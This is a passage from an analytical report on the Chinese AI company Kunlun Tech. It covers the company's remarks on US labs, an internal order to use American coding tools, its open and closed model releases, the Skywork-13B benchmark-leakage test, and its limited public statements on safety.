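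### Remarks about US companies

Zhou's most direct comments on a US laboratory concern OpenAI's video model, Sora. According to ShiZhen AI, he called Sora's failure a product mistake and did not think it counted against video generation as a business. He attributed the failure to OpenAI prioritizing work agents over video and losing important video engineers to Meta. He thought this created an opportunity for Chinese companies, though one with strong competition.

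If OpenAI gave up ground in video because agents for work were more valuable, it acted on a view of the market that Zhou reportedly shares, which is awkward for his own strategy. Kunlun Tech already owns apps that can show the videos, however, and could still do well in a field that a larger company considers secondary.

According to the post, he also complained that most Chinese robotics companies wait for Elon Musk's Optimus robot before building their own models. He blamed a division in Chinese companies between technical staff without decision-making power and managers without technical knowledge. He admitted that Kunlun Tech had the same problem and said it was now bringing engineers into product decisions.

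Google appears mainly in unsigned company text, where Kunlun Tech says it has matched or beaten Google's models. Neither Zhou nor Fang is quoted on Anthropic or on US limits on chip exports. The limits are relevant to Kunlun Tech because it bought a chip designer to secure its computing power, but the company described progress on the chips in its 2025 annual report summary without mentioning the limits.

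### The internal letter on coding tools

In February 2026 Kunlun Tech ordered its staff to use an American coding tool, either OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, according to an internal letter that DoNews reported on 26 February. The company would include AI coding skills in performance reviews and wanted development to become 50% more efficient. Staff who fell short faced a system that removes the lowest-ranked 5% to 20%.

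DoNews did not say who signed the letter. Either Zhou or Fang could have issued such an order, so there is no good basis for attributing the letter to one of them. It is unclear whether the company dismissed anyone under the order. In a 2013 guiding case, China's Supreme People's Court held that ranking last in a review does not by itself prove that an employee is incompetent, so employees could have challenged dismissals made on that ground alone.

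OpenAI and Anthropic had both released powerful new coding models earlier that month, and engineers at large technology companies said they had stopped writing code themselves (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*). Kunlun Tech's managers seem to have reacted within about three weeks.

The order probably conflicted with the suppliers' rules. OpenAI did not offer its services in mainland China. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred companies more than half owned by businesses based in China, wherever those companies operate. That would cover Kunlun Tech and its majority-owned subsidiaries abroad. An undisclosed agreement with either supplier could have allowed the order, but one with Anthropic would have to be an exception to its ownership rule.

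Both tools can be set up to run on other companies' models, so staff could in principle have used Claude Code with a Chinese model. But the order more likely referred to the American models, since it named these two products only weeks after the new releases.

The letter is fairly strong evidence that the company rated its own coding models below American ones. By then it had released Skywork-OR1 for mathematics and code, a model for software agents called Skywork-SWE-32B, and a product that builds websites from plain instructions, but its managers still named two American tools for their own engineers. Skywork AI released another model for agents and coding, SkyClaw-v1.0, in May, perhaps partly to close the gap.

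Losing Codex and Claude Code would slow Kunlun Tech's engineers down, but they could switch to Chinese tools with some loss of quality. The company also depends on American models for some of what it sells. According to TMTPost, its ApiFree service buys access to GPT, Claude, Gemini and other models in bulk and resells it at a higher price. If the American suppliers enforced their restrictions, ApiFree would lose some of its best-known products, and Kunlun Tech's own text models would be a poor substitute.

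## Which models has Kunlun Tech opened, and what has it said about safety?

Kunlun Tech has published many of its text, image and game-world models for anyone to download, but it sells access to its newest video and music models. If a company publishes a model's weights, its trained parameters, anyone with enough computing power can run and adapt the model. To rebuild it or check how its developers made it, outsiders also need the training code and data. The licence determines what they may legally do with the weights, code and data. One strict test of openness, included in the European Open Source AI Index's *SkyReels* entry, is whether licences approved by the Open Source Initiative cover the whole project, including data sources and training code.

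The company says it opened its first five projects on 15 December 2022, including a chatbot and the music project SkyMusic (Kunlun Tech's *About Us*). Its most complete release came in October 2023.

### Skywork-13B and the leakage test

In October 2023, Wei, Zhao and colleagues presented Skywork-13B, a Chinese and English language model with 13 billion parameters, in *Skywork*. They published the weights of a base version and a chat version, along with checkpoints saved during training, which let researchers study how the model's abilities developed. They also released 150 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one). The paper gives the mix of training data and reports that training ran for 39 days on 512 Nvidia A800 chips.

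The paper's subtitle calls Skywork-13B "more open" because, according to the paper, many organisations published finished weights but withheld what others needed to reproduce their models. The Skywork-13B release went further, but the published text was less than 3% of a corpus of over six trillion tokens, so nobody could have rebuilt the model from it. The company's own licence allowed commercial use without a separate application, according to Skywork.

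Wei and colleagues also proposed a test for whether a model had trained on benchmark questions. They compared the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text, on three sets of school maths problems: the training problems of the GSM8K benchmark, its test problems, and similar problems written by GPT-4. A model that has seen none of them should have about the same loss on all three. A much lower loss on the training problems suggests that the developers trained on them. If the loss on the test problems is well below the loss on the GPT-4 problems, the test problems may have leaked into the training data.

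| Model | Training problems | Test problems | GPT-4 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-13B | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 |

By this test, Skywork-13B looks clean. Alibaba's Qwen-14B had probably trained on the training problems, which makes its score hard to compare with others but is not cheating. Aquila2-34B shows both warning signs, though Wei and colleagues called the second only an anomaly that deserved further study.

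However, the test can miss training on other problems of the same kind, which should lower all three losses together and leave no gap. Skywork-13B's developers did something similar. In a second stage of training, about a fifth of the data came from a collection of exercises and exam questions, which they acknowledged was closely related to popular benchmarks. They reported that after just one billion tokens of this data, an early checkpoint's GSM8K score rose from 6.9 to 40.7, while its predictions of ordinary English and Chinese text got worse. The clean result therefore rules out one way of inflating a score but not the one the team used, which outsiders know about only because the paper was frank about its training.

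### What is open and what is closed

In the summary of its 2025 annual report, Kunlun Tech said it had 82 models and 14 datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Many of the models are variants of the same work. For example, eight are the reward models described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which grade other models' answers and have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the main releases since 2025.

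| Models | Purpose | Released | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-R1V, versions 1 to 3 | Reasoning about images and text | March to July 2025 | Weights |
| Skywork-OR1 | Maths and code | April 2025 | Weights |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Grading answers | July 2025 | Weights |
| SkyReels V1 to V3 | Video | February 2025 to January 2026 | Weights |
| SkyReels V4 | Video with sound | February 2026 | Paid access |
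| Mureka V8 and V9 | Music | January and March 2026 | Website and paid access |
| Matrix-Game 2.0, 3.0 and 3.5 | Game worlds | August 2025 to August 2026 | Weights and code |

Some of these models began as other companies' open work. ComfyUI Wiki's *SkyReels-V2* page lists Alibaba's Wan2.1 as the model's base and says it is released under Skywork's own "community" licence, so it would fail the strict test above. On the download page for Skywork's *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026), the developers thank the makers of Wan2.2 for their "strong base model". Two reward models from 2024 have the names of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama in their titles. Keeping such models closed would have protected less than it seems, since a rival could have started from the same base.

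Kunlun Tech doesn't always use "open" to mean that a model's weights are available. Li Wenyao reported that all three models at the March 2026 forum were open for use. For Matrix-Game 3.0 this included the weights, but for SkyReels V4 and Mureka V9 it meant that customers could use them on the company's servers. Kunlun Tech's 2024 annual report called Tiangong 3.0, which has 400 billion parameters, one of the largest open models of its kind, but the report's account of that year's open releases starts with a different model, Skywork-MoE.

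As its revenue has grown, the company has become more closed in video but more open in world models. It opened three generations of SkyReels, its video model, then offered the fourth and strongest through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model they cannot download. It may still open V4 later, as it did with V3, which it released in November 2025 and opened two months later, shortly before V4 replaced it. Among its world models, *Matrix-Game 3.5* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links to both code and weights. The paper lists its authors' employer as Riemann Dynamics rather than Skywork AI, but Fang launched the model for Kunlun Tech, and ten of the 17 authors had also worked on version 3.0.

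Kunlun Tech seems to close a model once it can sell access to it. It sells songwriting tools through Mureka and video generation through SkyReels V4, whereas its world models don't have much of a market yet. This explains the difference better than revenue alone, because most of the company's AI income comes from people watching dramas.

The company has continued to publish its methods after closing the weights. *SkyReels-V4* (2026), by Skywork AI's SkyReels Team, describes the model's design, each stage of training and the amount of data used. Outsiders can learn from this, but without the weights they have to judge the model by its output and rankings. The report listed V4 as fourth for image-to-video with sound on 18 March 2026. Nine days later, the company presented it at the forum as first in that category.

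### Zhou's name on the papers

The Skywork-13B paper lists 30 authors, with Zhou last and Fang, then Kunlun Tech's chief executive, second to last. It came out two years before Zhou formally took over the AI business, so his name on it is good evidence that he was already connected with the company's models.

Zhou is still listed as an author on some of the later papers. The references in the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) list him as last author of a paper on a reward model for images and text. He is also the last author of *Matrix-Game 3.0* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026), but he does not appear on the version 3.5 report, and the SkyReels V4 report names no individuals.

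In machine learning, the last place in an author list usually goes to the head of the laboratory, who may have set the direction, found the money or only approved the work. The Matrix-Game 3.0 report marks five people as equal main contributors and three as project leads, and Zhou is in neither group. The author lists suggest that he wants his name on the research, which is unusual for an owner with a background in games and investment, but they do not show that he designed the models.

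### Why give models away?

The Skywork-13B paper makes the fullest argument for openness that carries either Zhou's or Fang's name. It calls for a return to a community in which "progress is not hampered by commercial considerations". Zhou and Fang are two of its 30 authors, so the wording may not be theirs. The company later gave more practical reasons in unsigned text. In its 2024 annual report, Kunlun Tech wrote that opening a reasoning model had lowered technical barriers, attracted developers from around the world and helped AI reach commercial use. It said it had opened SkyReels-V1 to make AI short dramas cheaper to produce.

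This last reason fits the business well. DramaWave needs many dramas, and if outside studios can make them more cheaply, the platform should be able to buy more at lower prices. The drawback is that rival platforms can use the same model. But Kunlun Tech was earning very little from selling access to models at the time, so it gave up little income by publishing one.

The company's reputation has also grown. Its two reward models from 2024 had nearly 700,000 downloads by the time of that annual report, and the SkyReels series later reached about 300,000. In July 2025 Hugging Face included the company in a list of 16 leading Chinese open-source developers, alongside Alibaba and Tencent. But interest varies widely between models. The download page for Matrix-Game 3.0 showed only 172 downloads in a month, though that figure may not include people who got the model elsewhere.

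World models are the best example of outside developers building on the company's open models. Google kept Genie 3 closed, and a week after its launch Skywork AI presented Matrix-Game 2.0 as the open alternative (Skywork's *Matrix-Game 2.0 Launches as a Powerful Open-Source Alternative to Genie 3* (2025)). According to Kunlun Tech, a New York University team led by Saining Xie, a well-known researcher in image and video generation, then used it to build a multiplayer world model. Kunlun Tech benefited from this research without paying for it.

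Open work probably helps Kunlun Tech recruit too, since researchers like to publish and can show an open model to a future employer. In its 2024 annual report, the company warns that a shortage of AI specialists could cause projects to fail. The remedies it lists include pay, promotion, shares, training and an open, collaborative workplace, but not open models.

### Safety

Kunlun Tech discussed AI ethics most directly in the same annual report, where it described the issue as a financial risk. The company warned that ethical or legal disputes over its AI products could damage its reputation and lead to penalties, compensation and losses, and that ethical disputes could spread quickly on social media. It planned a team to monitor public opinion, with standard procedures for data leaks and ethical controversies. Fang, then chief executive, vouched for the report's accuracy along with the directors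 and other senior managers. He is therefore formally answerable for the passage, but it is not a personal statement of his views.

Investors expect a risk section to describe dangers to the company, so the narrow focus is normal. But a plan for handling controversy takes effect after something has gone wrong, so it can't replace testing whether a model can help someone commit fraud or whether an agent will stay within its instructions.

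Chinese regulation covers part of the gap. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China have had to assess and register services that could influence public opinion. According to the annual report, 302 services had been registered by the end of 2024. Kunlun Tech opened its Tiangong assistant to all consumers in February 2024, so it would have needed to register that service. The required tests mainly cover content, such as banned political material, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, and provide much less evidence about loss of control. The rules also don't apply to services offered only abroad, where Kunlun Tech earns most of its revenue.

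Misuse is a more immediate concern for SkyReels V4 than for the company's text models. The model can turn a picture of a person and a sample of speech into a video of that person talking, which is useful both for making dramas and for impersonating people. The SkyReels Team had 50 professionals judge it on more than 2,000 prompts, scoring how well it followed instructions, how well sound matched picture, and the quality of image, movement and audio. A model could score highly on all five and still produce a convincing fake of a real person. Kunlun Tech may filter requests to the paid service, but these scores would not reflect that.

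Selling V4 through an API lets the company block requests and close accounts. It has no such control over weights people have already downloaded. In the notice accompanying its open language models, Skywork warns of "unpredictable risks" and accepts no responsibility if anyone misleads, abuses or misuses them. Such disclaimers are common, but they leave any safeguards to the user. Kunlun Tech presented the API as a way to serve different customers' needs, so there is no good reason to think it closed V4 for safety.

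The company has done some work that could make models safer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tests its reward models, which score other models' answers, on safety among other qualities. A reward model does well on such a test if it scores a refusal above a harmful answer, and other developers can use it to train their own models to refuse. This work is useful, but a reward model's good results are not evidence that Kunlun Tech's own chatbots and agents behave safely.

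Kunlun Tech describes one concrete precaution for its agents. The browser agent, which clicks through websites for the user, runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to protect security and privacy. A sandbox limits the damage from a mistake or a malicious website, but it helps less if the user has given the agent access to an email or bank account, because the agent can then do harm without leaving the sandbox. The desktop agent reads files on the user's computer without uploading them, which is good for privacy, but it raises a related problem because it works directly among the user's documents.

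Linky, the company's app for talking to AI characters, carries a different kind of risk. The annual report summary describes it as a source of companionship and emotional interaction, and presents longer conversations and greater willingness to pay as successes. For a lonely or very young user, either could be a sign of dependence. The passage does not mention age limits or protections for vulnerable users, but the summary is a short document for shareholders and may omit them.
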